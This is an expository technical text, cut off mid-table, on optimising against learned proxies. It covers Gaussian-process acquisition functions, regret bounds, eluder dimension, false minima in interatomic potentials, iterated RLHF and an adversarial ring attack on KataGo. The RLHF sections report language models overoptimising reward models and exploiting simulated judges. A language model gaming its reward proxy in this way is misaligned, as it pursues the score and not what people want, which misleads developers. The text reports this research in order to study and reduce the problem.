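Here y is the vector of labels, K is the matrix of covariances between the labelled inputs, k(x) is the vector of covariances between x and those inputs, and σ² is the variance of the noise in a label. The labels appear only in the first formula, so if the plant at 40 grams had died, the grower would have a different mean but the same widths, unless the grower changed the kernel in response.

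### Choosing the next label

An *acquisition function* turns the mean and the width into a score, and the input with the highest score gets the next label. The *upper confidence bound* is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. *Expected improvement* is the average amount by which the new value would beat the best value so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. If b is the best value so far, s(x) is the standard deviation at x, and z = (μ(x) − b)/s(x), then

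expected improvement = (μ(x) − b)Φ(z) + s(x)φ(z),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of a standard normal variable.

| Dose | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean + 2 standard deviations | Expected improvement | True yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 g | 5.2 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 87 g | 4.6 | 1.7 | 8.1 | 0.43 | 6.9 |
| 103 g | 4.3 | 1.9 | 8.2 | 0.41 | 7.0 |
| 200 g | 4.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 0.34 | 2.0 |

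A grower who always picks the highest mean stays at 40 grams. Expected improvement leads to 87 grams and the upper confidence bound to 103, both close to the real peak at 100. After the plant at 103 grams yields 7 kilograms, the upper confidence bound leads next to about 145 grams, which yields 6 kilograms. The grower then has trials on both sides of the peak.

Pure active learning tries to reduce uncertainty everywhere, so it picks the dose with the largest standard deviation, which is 200 grams, where the plant yields 2 kilograms. Srinivas and colleagues note that this rule gathers at least 63 per cent of the information that the best choice of the same number of inputs would give. But it ignores the yields, so it tests hopeless doses as readily as promising ones. That makes sense for a designer who doesn't yet know where an optimiser will search, but it is wasteful for one who only wants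 the peak.

Srinivas and colleagues compared such rules for finding the hottest place, using readings from 46 temperature sensors. The upper confidence bound and expected improvement both clearly beat the rules that used only the mean or only the variance. They had estimated the kernel from earlier readings of the same sensors, so the widths of the confidence intervals came from passively collected data.

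The two acquisition functions also differ in when testing stops. If B's width of 3 stands for two standard deviations, its expected improvement over A is 0.23. With a width of 0.5, it is about 0.000002, which is still positive. An engineer who uses expected improvement therefore has to decide when the expected gain is too small to justify another test.

### What the GP-UCB theorem guarantees

Srinivas and colleagues called the upper-confidence-bound rule GP-UCB and proved a limit on its *regret*, the total amount by which its choices fall short of the best input. Suppose that there are |D| possible inputs, that the true function is a random draw from the Gaussian process, and that its prior variance is at most 1. In round t, the rule adds √β_t standard deviations to the mean, with

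β_t = 2 log(|D| t²π² / 6δ).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after any number of rounds T satisfies

R_T ≤ √(C T β_T γ_T), where C = 8 / log(1 + σ⁻²).

The proof starts with the case where every true value lies within one width of its prediction. The chosen input has the highest upper limit, so that limit is at least as high as the best input's true value. The chosen input's true value is at most two widths below the same limit. The choice can therefore fall short of the best by at most twice its width, so a large shortfall can happen only at an uncertain input, and labelling that input makes it less uncertain.

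The term γ_T limits how long this can go on. It is the largest *information gain* possible from T labels, meaning the most they could reduce uncertainty about the function, in nats:

γ_T = the maximum over sets of T inputs of ½ log det(I + σ⁻²K).

If the values of different inputs are unrelated, γ_T grows in proportion to T until every input has a label, and the theorem guarantees very little before then. Uncertain inputs run out much sooner when each label also reduces uncertainty about nearby inputs. γ_T grows like d log T for linear functions of d variables and like (log T)^(d+1) for the squared exponential kernel, so the average regret shrinks towards zero in both settings.

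The most useful part of the proof for extremal Goodhart is the bound on the sum of the squared shortfalls, which is at most Cβ_Tγ_T. This limits the number of bad trials, whereas a loop that always picks the highest estimate has no such limit. For the team's one-dimensional test (1,000 possible inputs, a length-scale of 0.2 on a range from 0 to 1, and a noise variance of 0.025), at most roughly 9,000 rounds in the first million can fall short by a full prior standard deviation. For the first 1,000 rounds, the limit is roughly 2,700, which exceeds the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing. GP-UCB did at least as well as the other methods within those 1,000 rounds, so the rule probably becomes useful sooner than the theorem guarantees.

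The optimiser may therefore still try inputs where the proxy is far too high, but under the theorem's conditions this becomes rare. Under the rule, it also keeps testing inputs like B until their upper limits fall below the best known value. The theorem applies only to a fixed range of inputs, so it provides no protection if the optimiser can later go outside that range.

### How the widths go wrong

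The widths depend heavily on the length-scale. If the grower assumes 400 grams instead of 40, the same plant at 40 grams gives an estimate of 5.2 kilograms at 100 grams, with a standard deviation of only 0.3. The true yield is 7, six standard deviations higher. The curve is so smooth that a few more labels would correct this mistake. But the version of the theorem for continuous ranges requires smooth functions, so it does not cover a case where every plant suddenly dies above some dose.

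Srinivas and colleagues also proved a version for functions that are not draws from the prior. The function must still be smooth in the sense that the kernel defines, with a known limit on its complexity. This version needs much wider confidence intervals. In round 100, with δ = 0.1, the formula requires more than 300 standard deviations even if the information gain is only 1 nat. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) explains that the regret bound is also weaker, growing like γ_T√T instead of √(Tγ_T). The bound is then useful only if γ_T grows more slowly than √T.

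Practitioners use much smaller confidence widths than the original theorem requires. For 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.1, the theorem requires about 6 standard deviations in round 100. Srinivas and colleagues found that the rule worked better with β a fifth as large, which gives less than 3 standard deviations, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover that setting.

Adding variables also weakens the correlation between inputs. With a length-scale of 0.2, two random inputs between 0 and 1 typically have a correlation of about 0.12. With ten such variables at the same length-scale, the typical correlation is about one in a billion. Nearly every unlabelled input then keeps its full prior uncertainty, so the acquisition function has almost no basis for choosing between them. Increasing the length-scale to 0.63 brings the correlation back to 0.12, but this assumes that the function changes about three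 times more slowly along each variable.

The regret bound deteriorates in the same way. For the squared exponential kernel, it limits the squared average regret after T rounds with d variables to (log T)^(d+1)/T, ignoring constants. With one variable, this limit is about 0.05 after 1,000 rounds. With ten variables, it falls below 1 permanently only after about 5 × 10¹⁷ rounds.

Maximising the acquisition function can also exploit errors in the widths, because the function is itself a learned score. The search tends to correct widths that are too large but not those that are too small, as it does with the estimates.

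Researchers often measure a neural network's uncertainty by the disagreement within a *committee*, a set of networks trained separately on similar data. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviews more than seventy studies of *interatomic potentials*, models that predict the energies of groups of atoms and the forces on them. In several comparisons, a committee's disagreement was only weakly and unreliably related to its true error. The review concludes that uncertainty estimates are often least reliable where they matter most. Selecting structures only for high uncertainty can also lead to labelling distorted ones that would never occur, and in at least one case random selection produced a better model.

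### Eluder dimension

A simple formula gives the exact uncertainty of a Gaussian process, but many proxies are neural networks, which have no such formula. The *eluder dimension*, which applies to any class of functions, measures how often a learner that fits all earlier labels can still mispredict a new input.

Choose a tolerance ε. An input x is independent of the inputs x₁, …, xₙ if two functions f and g in the class satisfy

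√( Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² ) ≤ ε and |f(x) − g(x)| > ε.

In other words, the earlier labels do not determine the value of x. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is independent of those before it, with the same tolerance of at least ε used throughout.

For linear functions of d variables, the eluder dimension is about d log(1/ε). In *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Yang and Ma (2022) proved that it can be far larger even for very simple neural networks. In *Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang (2022) states their result for one-layer networks of ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. The eluder dimension of these networks is at least of order ε^−(d−1). With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is a billion,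 compared with about 23 for linear functions.

A ReLU unit can output zero for nearly all inputs and rise only in a small patch. With many input variables, that patch could be in a huge number of places, and a label of zero rules out only a few of them. Dong and colleagues proved that the number of labels needed to find the highest point of such a function can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even when the labels contain no noise.

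Exploration can make matters worse. An optimistic rule, which assumes the best that the data allow, may search these patches one after another. Dong and colleagues showed that this can waste exponentially many labels even when the true function is linear, because the learner allows for the possibility that it is a neural network. The usual regret bound for optimistic rules is about the square root of the product of T and the eluder dimension. Zhang points out that setting ε to 1/T makes the eluder dimension at least of order T^(d−1), so the bound grows at least as fast as T and guarantees nothing.

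These are worst cases, and there are several ways to avoid them. In 2020, Foster and Rakhlin proposed a method that doesn't depend on optimism. Given a short list of options, it tries each one with a probability that falls as its estimated value drops further below the best estimate. The regret then depends on the number of options and on how well the learner can predict their values, so a large eluder dimension doesn't increase it. Dong and colleagues note that the method needs either a discrete list of options or a linear structure. It would suit a choice between twenty designs better than a search through all possible texts.

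Dong and colleagues' solution is to aim for a local peak instead of the highest one. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the option with the highest predicted value, but it trains the model to predict the slope and curvature of the true value as well as the value itself. For two-layer networks and noise-free labels, they proved that the algorithm's average performance approaches that of a local peak or better, and that the number of labels needed doesn't grow with the number of input variables. This guarantee helps against extremal Goodhart because the search can't stay on false peaks indefinitely, although it may miss a higher real peak.

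Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, argue that the standard eluder dimension is too pessimistic because it counts surprises from models that are far from the truth. They studied generalised linear models, which pass a linear score through a fixed curve, for example to predict the probability that someone clicks on an advertisement. If the scores range from −S to S, the standard dimension can grow exponentially with S. Their *localised* version counts only models whose predictions are already close to the truth, and it is at most about d log(1/ε).

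The exponential factor moves from the part of the regret bound that grows quickly with the number of rounds to a part that grows much more slowly. This helps a long search, but it helps less with extremal Goodhart, where the difficulty is often getting a roughly correct model of the extremes in the first place. However, the team's lower bound for click models contains the factor exp(S/4300), which stays close to 1 unless both S and the number of variables run into the thousands. Neither the lower bound nor the localised result covers neural networks in general, so the gap between a billion and a few dozen remains unresolved for most proxies.

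### False low-energy states in simulated materials

Materials science is a good test case because its labels are hard to obtain but reliable enough to check a search's results afterwards. For an interatomic potential, each label comes from a quantum-mechanical calculation, usually density functional theory (DFT). Atoms tend to settle into low-energy arrangements, so a simulation that uses the potential spends most of its time where the predicted energy is low. If the potential wrongly predicts a low energy for some arrangement, the simulation can get stuck there.

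In *Accelerating the Training and Improving the Reliability of Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Kang, Purcell and colleagues (2024) trained potentials for 112 solids on passive data from DFT simulations. All of them predicted energies on held-out data to within 1 meV (a thousandth of an electronvolt) per atom, but ten were badly wrong outside the range of their training data. Nine had false low-energy states, and the tenth, for copper iodide, lacked a real one.

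The potential for silver gallium selenide (AgGaSe₂) trained on 300 passive labels did very well on the test data. But in a room-temperature simulation, the atoms suddenly formed a defect after 480 picoseconds. DFT gave that arrangement a very unfavourable energy, and adding more passive data didn't help.

The team then used a labelling loop with a committee of six networks, starting with 30 labelled structures and adding 30 more each round from simulations that used the committee's average forces. The selection rule favoured structures on which the networks disagreed unusually strongly, but mostly avoided those with very high predicted energies. The loop removed the false state in AgGaSe₂. It also found the missing state in copper iodide, where the initial potential had made the real defect look unstable. That mistake resembles the engineer's underestimate of B, and uncertainty directed the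 loop towards it. Chepkasov and colleagues report that these corrections took about 300 to 330 additional DFT calculations.

Labelling structures the simulation visited was not enough on its own, since the false state remained after 300 labels when the team picked structures at random from the potential's own simulations. The measure of uncertainty also mattered. The loop that corrected AgGaSe₂ used the networks' largest disagreement about the force on any one atom. Of two other loops, one used disagreement about the total energy and the other used disagreement about how irregularly the atoms were vibrating. Their simulations never reached the false state, so they had nothing to correct. Even in the successful loop, the potential improved only in rounds when a simulation happened to reach the false state.

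The potential's average error on ordinary structures also jumped when the loop added labels from the false state, because there were too few of these labels to fit that region well. Kang and colleagues considered the new error acceptable, at less than 0.5 meV per atom. A designer who judged the loop by its error on the passive test data would have seen that error rise just as the loop fixed the serious problem.

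No new false states appeared in AgGaSe₂ during 30 further simulations of one nanosecond each. That is encouraging, but a state that the atoms entered about once every 10 nanoseconds would still have a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in 30 nanoseconds. The team warns that a rare event may turn up later, and that the potential may fail at higher temperatures. It recommends restarting the loop whenever a simulation shows high uncertainty.

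A longer test on lithium gives stronger evidence that uncertainty can be a good guide to which structures to label. As Chepkasov and colleagues report, Podryabinkin and Shapeev simulated 128 atoms at the melting point for half a microsecond. They requested a label whenever a measure related to leverage showed that a structure lay too far outside the training data. About 50 additional labels were enough to avoid any failure. A comparison method that added a label every 100 steps used 1,500 labels, and its simulations still failed after about 150 picoseconds.

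These simulations are fairly weak optimisers because they follow the natural motion of the atoms. A *structure search* is stronger because it looks for the arrangement with the lowest energy. Bernstein, Csányi and Deringer (2019), in *De novo exploration and self-guided learning of potential-energy surfaces*, built a labelling loop around such a search, starting from random structures. For boron, the error in the energy of the most stable crystal fell from 175 to 51 meV per atom in one round, when the search first found a distorted version of that crystal. After 2,500 labels, the error was below 4 meV per atom. The loop can therefore find a real optimum without prior examples, but accuracy at one known crystal is weak evidence that the model has no false optima elsewhere.

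In *Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization*, Marcial, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) ran structure searches with twelve ready-made potentials, several trained on more than 100 million structures. Nearly all led to the correct crystal for most of the compounds. But for silver perchlorate (AgClO₄), all twelve produced false low-energy structures containing oxygen molecules. For eleven of them, the predicted energy of the lowest-energy false structure was between 157 and 221 meV per atom below that of the real crystal.

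MatterSim, one of the twelve, was trained using active learning and still failed. Marcial and colleagues expect that adding structures with oxygen molecules would fix the failure, and that uncertainty estimates would flag such structures early. The added structures are a plausible fix, though they did not test it. It is less certain that uncertainty estimates would flag the structures, because a committee of models that all make the same mistake may show little disagreement.

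More data can even add false stable structures if the labels come from the wrong places. Cărare, Thiemann and colleagues (2025), in *Global properties of the energy landscape*, trained potentials for six small molecules and then added structures along the real paths between stable ones. The potentials became much more accurate on the real stable structures and the paths between them, but searches using the new potentials found more physically impossible stable structures than before. The added data included none of the false structures that the searches had found, so the experiment did not test whether labelling those would have removed them.

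A strong search can also find errors in the labels. For sodium cyanamide (Na₂CN₂), Marcial and colleagues' searches found a structure that was slightly more stable than the known crystal according to the standard DFT method, but less stable by 16 to 56 meV per atom according to every other DFT method they tried. More labels from the standard method would only have confirmed the mistake. In the same searches, however, a new structure for a compound of magnesium, boron and carbon (MgB₃C₃) was more stable than the best previously proposed one under every DFT method tested.

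## Online preference collection for language models

The training loop for an interatomic potential gets its labels from a calculation, while the loop for a language model uses choices between answers, made by people or by a model that stands in for them. Developers call the language-model loop *iterated* or *online* reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In each round, the current language model writes two answers to each of a set of prompts, and a judge chooses the better one. The developer then fits the reward model to these choices, usually with the *Bradley–Terry model*, under which answer A beats answer B with probability

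1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

R is the reward model's score, so an answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88 per cent. The developer trains the language model to maximise the score minus a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. The newly trained model then writes the answers for the next round.

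### From games to chat assistants

Christiano and colleagues already worked this way in 2017, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, with game-playing agents instead of language models. People watched two short clips of an agent and picked the better one. As *B-Pref* (2021) explains, the reward model scored every step of a clip, and the sum of those scores replaced R in the formula. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. That is under four seconds per comparison, and judging two long answers from a language model takes much longer.

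A team working on summaries used a similar loop in 2020. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then applied it to a chat assistant at Anthropic, updating the reward model and the language model about once a week with new human choices. They did this because their reward models were poorly calibrated at high scores, so a high-scoring answer that led another by two points no longer had an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. The likely reason, given in *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), is that the reward model was trained on the initial model's answers, which mostly earned low scores, so its training data included few answers like those that optimisation produces.

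Lambert describes how Anthropic measured the resulting overoptimisation. The team split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimised against one model and scored the results with both. A gap between the two scores reveals errors that come from one half of the data, but not errors that both models share. Two models trained on the same kind of answers may well share errors about very different answers.

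Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, considered online human feedback usually infeasible for open-source groups, so they used a preference model trained on public datasets instead. The controlled experiments below also use simulated judges. Simulated judges are cheap and consistent, but they rate answers that exploit their weaknesses as good.

### Four rounds with a small language model

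Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether iterating RLHF fixes overoptimisation, postpones it or replaces one form of it with another. They used a language model with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters made the preference choices. Each of the four rounds added choices on 1,000 prompts, then ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning with a very weak KL penalty. Nearly every version was run with eight random seeds.

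In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and became negative. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergences, regardless of how the team combined data across rounds. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the improvement leveled off after about three rounds.

Importance sampling would need about 10⁸⁷ labels from the starting model to cover a shift of 200 nats. A proxy fitted to 1,000 choices had therefore generalised far beyond its training data before it failed.

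Pooling the choices from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. That result alone is weak evidence that the loop helped, because the pooled dataset was four times the size of the first one, and Gao and colleagues had found that proxies do little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. But Wolf and colleagues also tested two versions in which the dataset stayed the same size, one using only the newest choices and the other using a sample from all rounds. Both prevented the collapse, so labels on the optimiser's own answers helped even without a larger dataset.

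Pooling probably did better than using only the newest choices because each round restarted training from the same initial language model. The language model wrote the older kinds of answer again as its scores rose, so the reward model still had to score those correctly.

Keeping the old reward models worked less well than keeping the old data. With the smaller reward models, neither averaging the scores from all rounds nor averaging the models' weights clearly improved on using the latest model alone. With the larger ones, by the fourth round, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the results of pooling the data.

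Average scores can hide errors on rare, high-scoring answers, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. The mismatch grew again at high KL divergence in every round, and fastest in the first. Some overoptimisation therefore remained after four rounds, whatever the design.

The language model's starting point in each round mattered as much as the data. Restarting from the original model was the safest choice. A model that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A version that restarted with the same kind of data improved every round. Starting each round partway between the previous round's start and end gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

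A language model keeps what it learned from the faulty proxy, even after new labels correct it. The tomato grower doesn't have this problem, because the refitted curve gives a new dose regardless of the last one. Prolonged optimisation also made the model's answers less varied. If the two answers in a pair are nearly the same, the judge's choice between them contains little information, which would make later rounds less effective at correcting the proxy.

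The loop is not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model *performatively stable* if it would not change when refitted on answers from the language model trained against it. Perdomo and colleagues had earlier proved that repeated refitting converges to such a model under certain conditions. One is that a small change in the reward model must change the answers only slightly. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, because a small change in scores can lead to very different answers.

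Stability would not guarantee good answers either. The seller who charged 8 had a stable estimate of demand, but the best price was 5.

### New labels after every batch

Wolf and colleagues' loop had four rounds. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated their models after every 64 choices. The team, from Google DeepMind, trained a 9-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma on up to 200,000 prompts, with one choice per prompt. The judge was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The team compared four ways of collecting labels:

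| Method | Source of the labelled answers | When the models change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Once, after all the choices |
| Periodic | The latest model | Every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices |
| Online | The current model | After every batch of 64 choices |
| Uncertainty-guided | The current model, using the pair with the least certain winner | After every batch of 64 choices |

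The periodic method uses the procedure that Wolf and colleagues found safest. It pools all the choices so far and retrains both models from their original starting points. That takes a lot of computing, which limits how often a developer can do it. The online methods need less computing because they adjust the existing models a little after each batch.

The uncertainty-guided method adds a committee of 100 small networks to the reward model, which increases its size by less than 5 per cent. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers. Each network predicts the winner of every pair of answers, and the judge sees the pair on which the predictions vary most. For a prompt that asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the most informative pair was “positive” and “Neutral”, and the least informative was “Positive.” and “Positive sentiment.”

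The team measured success by how often the judge would prefer the trained model's answers to the starting model's. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the uncertainty-guided method matched offline training on 200,000. The online method without guidance also did much better than offline training. Training for too long doesn't by itself explain the poor offline result, because the team saved the model at intervals and kept the version with the highest win rate on separate prompts.

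The reward model contributed to the online methods' success. After each batch, the language model also trained on 64 more prompts that no judge had labelled, using only the reward model's scores. Updating the language model directly from the choices, without a reward model, worked somewhat better than offline training but much less well than the online method. A frequently corrected reward model can therefore make each label more useful, even though it is still a proxy.

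The paper also projects that a million uncertainty-guided choices would match a billion offline ones, a gain of 1,000 times. This comes from fitting the formula

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to each method's results, where w is the win rate after n choices and a and b are fitted numbers. The offline experiments used at most 200,000 choices, so the projection extends that curve by a factor of 5,000. The formula also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100 per cent. If the uncertainty-guided method levelled off earlier, the gain could be far smaller. If offline training levelled off at a low enough win rate, a billion choices would not be enough to catch up. Only the tenfold gain is a measurement.

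Earlier online methods were inefficient, but a more serious problem was that their win rate rose for a while and then collapsed, even though each batch brought new labels on the current model's answers. Asghari and colleagues found a fix in the rule that updates the language model. For each pair, the rule changes an answer's probability in proportion to a signal, p − 1/2, where p is the reward model's estimate of that answer's chance of winning. If one answer has an estimated 70 per cent chance, its signal is +0.2 and the other's is −0.2.

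The team prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number, which they call an “affirmative nudge”, to every signal. A nudge of 0.05, for example, would change the two signals to +0.25 and −0.15. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier version of the model avoided it, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

One plausible explanation is that reducing the probability of a poor answer raises the probability of other text, including text the model would almost never write. The nudge raises the probability of answers the model did write, which helps keep it close to ordinary text. If so, the optimiser's update rule at least partly caused the collapse, and more labels alone would not have prevented it.

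The same simulated judge supplied the labels and determined the win rates, so the experiment measures how efficiently a language model learns what this judge prefers. Asghari and colleagues argue that the result should carry over to people because the judge is much larger than the models trained on its labels, and so has more complex preferences than those models can easily represent. But a model that learned to exploit the judge would also have had a higher win rate. The experiment also did not measure the gap between proxy and true value, so it is weaker evidence about extremal Goodhart than about how many labels a model needs.

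### Greedy sampling and the KL penalty

The online method worked well even without uncertainty estimates. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, give a theoretical reason why a loop may not need an exploration bonus. They assume that the true value of an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that the developer wants to maximise

average true value − (1/η) × KL divergence from the starting model.

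A larger η means a weaker penalty. In each round, the judge compares one answer from the current model with one from the starting model. The developer then refits the reward model and optimises against it without adding a term for uncertainty. This is called *greedy sampling*, although the language model still picks its answers at random.

Regret here is the total shortfall in the objective above, including the penalty. After T rounds it is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

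exp(η) · d · log(NT/δ),

where N is the number of candidate reward models and d is their eluder dimension, which measures how often new inputs can surprise a learner. For fixed η, and if d grows slowly, the regret grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The reason lies in the form of the best policy. For any reward function R, the language model that maximises the objective gives answer a the probability

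π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(ηR(a)) / Z,

where π₀ is the starting model and Z is the average of exp(ηR) over its answers. Since R lies between 0 and 1, both exp(ηR(a)) and Z lie between 1 and exp(η). The optimised model therefore gives every answer between exp(−η) and exp(η) times its original probability.

The lower limit solves the engineer's problem with design B. Suppose the engineer divides all values by 10, so the estimates after testing C are 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C, and the starting policy picks each design equally often. With η = 5, the formula gives A a probability of 55 per cent, B 33 per cent and C 12 per cent, so the engineer soon builds B and finds its true value is 0.6. With η = 100, the engineer builds B only about once in 22,000 rounds. The exploration therefore comes from the penalty, which is weaker when η is larger.

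The upper limit protects against errors on rare answers as a quantiliser does, with exp(η) in place of 1/q.

The proof uses both limits. Near the best policy, a small error in the estimated values lowers the objective by only about η times the error squared, because small departures from an optimum have no first-order effect. The optimised model may concentrate on answers where the errors are large, but it can't raise any answer's probability by more than a factor of exp(η), so the average squared error on its answers is at most exp(η) times the average on the starting model's answers. After t rounds of fitting the choices, the squared error is roughly proportional to d/t. The sum of 1/t over T rounds grows like log T, which gives the logarithm in the bound.

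The factor exp(η) is about 2.7 for η = 1, 150 for η = 5 and 5 × 10²¹ for η = 50. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that the best penalty weights for InstructGPT were around 0.01 and 0.02. Those weights correspond to η between 50 and 100 if the scores span one point, and to a larger exponent if they span more. At such settings, the theorem gives developers no useful guarantee.

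Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. Their simulations used six possible answers, a simple linear model of the judge and η = 1. Greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than methods with an exploration bonus. They did not test greedy sampling on a language model.

They also proved a similar result for passive data. If the dataset consists of choices between the starting model's own answers, the number of choices sufficient to come within ε of the best objective is about

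6η · exp(2η + 1) · log(N/δ) / ε.

Passive data can therefore also be enough when the penalty is strong. With η = 5, the exponential factor in the passive-data bound is exp(2η), or about 22,000, compared with about 150 in the online bound, although the two bounds measure different things. The theorems support limiting the optimiser as much as they support labelling its choices. Both also assume that one of the candidate reward models is exactly right, which would have been false for the grower who considered only straight lines.

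Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that even logarithmic regret understates how well greedy sampling works. Wu and colleagues count every small error in the language model's probabilities as regret, while Kang counts only the loss in true value from the answer that the reward model ranks first. Under Kang's assumptions, the total loss has a finite limit, however long the loop runs. With passive data, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of choices.

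That would be a strong result against extremal Goodhart, since the top-ranked answer is the one most likely to be overrated. But the result assumes that, under every candidate reward model, the best answer beats all others by at least a fixed margin. This may be reasonable for a short list of distinct options, but it is hard to believe for essays, because changing a word or two in the best essay usually produces another that is almost as good.

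### Whether exploration needs direction

Directed exploration could help where the KL penalty is weak, but a badly designed bonus can make the loop worse. Li and Yan prove this for a method called VPO, using an example with three possible answers, where X is worth 1 and Y and Z are worth 0. VPO gives a bonus to answers whose value relative to a benchmark is uncertain, and here the benchmark is X.

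There is a 4 in 9 chance that the first pair doesn't include X. The values of Y and Z relative to X are then uncertain, so the bonus favours them and the loop compares them with each other again. Those comparisons contain no information about X, whose probability falls to at most exp(−r/β), where r is the highest value the method considers possible and β is the weight of the KL penalty. There is at least a 16 per cent chance that the loop stays far from the best policy for exp(r/β)/2 rounds, which is about 240 million rounds if r/β is 20.

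Comparing each new answer with one from the starting model, as Wu and colleagues do, would solve this problem, because here the starting model gives X a third of the time. This method works badly when the starting model is poor. In Li and Yan's second example, the starting model nearly always gives a terrible answer. Two other answers are much better, but not equally good. Both win almost every comparison with the terrible one, so the comparisons give little information about which of the two is better.

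Li and Yan propose comparing answers from the two latest versions of the model, with a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between those versions. The comparisons become harder as the model improves. Their regret bound grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is about T^0.505 when β = 0.02. That is much faster than log T, but the bound has no exponential factor. They conjecture that any method that avoids this factor must learn more slowly over time.

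The theorem covers a single question with a fixed list of possible answers, and its bound includes the square of the number of answers. A list of 1,000 answers makes that factor a million, and there are vastly more than 1,000 possible essays, so the bound is not practical for language models either. The theorem does show that the exponential factor is avoidable in a small problem if the loop selects the right comparisons.

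Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a directed method on a real language model with 8 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the choices without fitting a separate reward model to them. A reward model again made the choices. Their exploration bonus resembles the leverage that chemists use, because it is large when a pair of answers differs in a way that earlier pairs rarely did.

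On prompts like those used in training, the win rate with plain DPO rose from 62.4 per cent after one round to 72.5 per cent after three. With the bonus, it reached 74.1 per cent. Repeating the loop thus added about ten points, and directing it with the bonus added another 1.6. Doubling the bonus gave 72.4 per cent, no better than plain DPO.

The gain was larger in a programming task. The labels there came from running the programs on test cases instead of from a simulated judge, so the improvement cannot come from exploiting a reward model. On problems of medium difficulty, the model solved 3.8 per cent before training, 14.5 per cent after three rounds of plain DPO and 18.8 per cent with the bonus.

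These differences in win rate can't be compared directly with Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving in labels, because a small gain in win rate can be worth many labels. If b is 0.1 in the formula for the win rate, for example, ten times as many choices would reduce the share of lost comparisons only from 30 to 24 per cent, and the 1.6 points from the bonus would be worth about 80 per cent more labels. The experiments also differed in how often they updated the model, with three rounds in one and an update after every 64 choices in the other.

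Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of forming the pairs. The win rate after three rounds on a broader set of prompts was 92.5 per cent when both answers came from the current model, and 91.7 per cent when one came from the previous model and the other from the starting model. The average reward was also clearly lower with the second method. This supports Li and Yan's concern about comparisons that are too easy. Wu and colleagues' theorem therefore applies to a form of pairing that may not be the best in practice.

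Directed exploration still depends on what the language model writes. Asghari and colleagues' method picks the most informative pair from 16 answers by the current model. If the model writes an excellent answer only once in a million tries, the chance that the 16 include one is less than 1 in 60,000, and the judge cannot label an answer the model has not written.

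## Repeated repair that did not end exploitation: Go programs and training environments

Wolf and colleagues still found some overoptimisation after four rounds of preference collection, and it is unclear whether more rounds would have removed it. The board game Go is a good place to test more rounds of repair, because labels are easy to get when the rules determine who won each finished game.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates each side's chance of winning, and KataGo uses it to examine many possible continuations before each move. Search is measured in *visits*, and about 64 per move are enough for superhuman play. The estimated chance of winning is the proxy,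 and the result of the game is the true value.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker trained only to beat KataGo. It practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network but not access its weights. It won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, but it loses to amateurs.

The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. A human player can avoid this by capturing the small group first.

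### Repairs to KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original attacker in 94 per cent of games even without any search, as the project website *Adversarial policies in Go* reports. But new attackers trained against the repaired networks kept winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give these results for four KataGo networks, each facing a ring attacker trained to beat it or a closely related version:

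| KataGo network | Time under repair | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
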